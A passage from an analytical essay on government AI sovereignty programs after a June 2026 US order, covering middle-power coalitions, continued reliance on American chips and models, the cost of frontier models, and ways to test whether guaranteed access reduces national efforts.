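CNAS's figures can't show whether the order increased the number of national programs, because they stop in June 2026 and nearly all the projects they count from that year began before the cutoff. The surge had already happened, with governments starting 51 projects in the second half of 2025, the most in any six months. Since at least January 2026, about half of new projects have had no disclosed foreign partner, a larger share than before. If the next update shows another rise, some of it will probably be a continuation of the earlier trend.

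### Middle-power coalitions

Early in 2026, before the order, Carney suggested that Canada, Britain and European countries join with Japan and South Korea to share computing and use their companies' places in the chip supply chain as a bargaining tool. Such a group would have some power, because the United States depends on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms to make advanced chips.

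Canada and Germany have gone furthest. Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, a struggling German AI company, and presented the deal as a diplomatic alliance between the two countries. According to *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026), Canada's AI minister showcased that alliance at a conference in September. Both steps are modest, and the purchase came before the June order.

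The Paris Call of November is broader but much less demanding. Canada signed it along with other countries and the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The signatories begin by describing a shared interest in AI that is safe, secure and "widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*). Since Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to sign the declaration, it is unlikely to be a plan for replacing American developers.

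Most of the more ambitious ideas are still proposals. Before a summit between Canada and the European Union in October, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged them to draft a charter for middle powers. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) proposed extending the charter to AI. *Locked in*, a November report from the British think tank IPPR, advises Britain to pool its capabilities with other middle powers while managing its dependence on American models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that no middle power can match the United States or China alone.

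American alliances compete with these plans. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip supply chains, and India joined it in February 2026. G7 leaders responded to the order by discussing a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. A country that expects to become a trusted partner has less reason to spend heavily on a coalition without the United States, and joining one might annoy Washington.

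### Most governments still buy

About two-thirds of the world's countries have no project in CNAS's index, and 40 percent of the countries in it have only one. Many countries with projects buy the main parts from the United States. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies take part in about half of these projects overall. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

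Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that products sold as a way to gain sovereignty often shift a country's dependence without ending it. They count 25 countries where Nvidia has helped set up "AI factories", its term for complete data centers, and 18 partnerships under the OpenAI for Countries program. A government that builds its software around Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to change supplier. Suppliers can also withdraw for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved a data center project in Britain.

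Still, I think critics sometimes understate the difference between kinds of dependence. A supplier can't switch off delivered chips or downloaded weights the way it can a subscription. A country that replaces a subscription with Nvidia hardware may therefore pay American companies more but still be protected, for a time, from a repeat of June 2026.

Cost is the main obstacle to going further. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defense budget, and its models still didn't match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Canada's stake in Cohere, which it will pay for in stages, comes to about 1 percent of Meta's planned investment. Meta also committed C$13 billion to a single data center in Alberta, compared with the C$2 billion the Canadian government had set aside for computing nationwide.

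Some analysts think governments are right not to try to build their own frontier models. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball 2026) advises middle powers to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Leicht's *import imperatives* recommends buying the best models through several import deals while keeping weaker ones at home as a reserve. This resembles the cheaper forms of fuel insurance, which rely on several suppliers and a stockpile. Ticino's translation model and France's civil service tool would fit such a policy.

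### Why sales are a poor test of a guaranteed offer

These six governments could all start a national program and keep foreign access, because their companies could buy American models whatever the state built at home. In terms of the earlier rule for starting a program, they had some benefits to lose but almost no chance of losing them as punishment. Under these conditions, even a government quite willing to trade its program away could have started one.

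States' access to foreign models was also not guaranteed. American companies such as Microsoft and Amazon have offered some protection by contract, promising to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. But a company can't promise what its government will do, and the US government made no commitment even to the fifteen countries that had just gained access to Mythos. If some governments built national models because they feared a cutoff, their decisions show how they respond to unreliable access. They might respond differently to access guaranteed by treaty, or to a copy of the weights held on their own soil.

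The lack of frontier programs is just as hard to interpret. Access to foreign models might have reduced demand for them, but so might the cost, and either would produce the same behavior in almost every country. South Korea and Japan could perhaps afford a serious attempt, but both have American military protection, which might also reduce demand. China is the only country outside the United States with a large frontier effort, and the US government has tried to restrict its access to chips and models rather than share them, so there is no example of a capable rival with good access.

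Comparing governments with different terms of access would give better evidence. Suppose the G7 scheme gave some countries a binding right to the newest models and left similar countries out. If governments train models from scratch because they fear being cut off, the countries with that right should start fewer such models or let existing ones lapse, while still funding language data and local companies. If their spending on large independent models rose just as fast, prestige, industry or security would better explain it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Washington would probably choose partners that already trusted it and had the least interest in competing.
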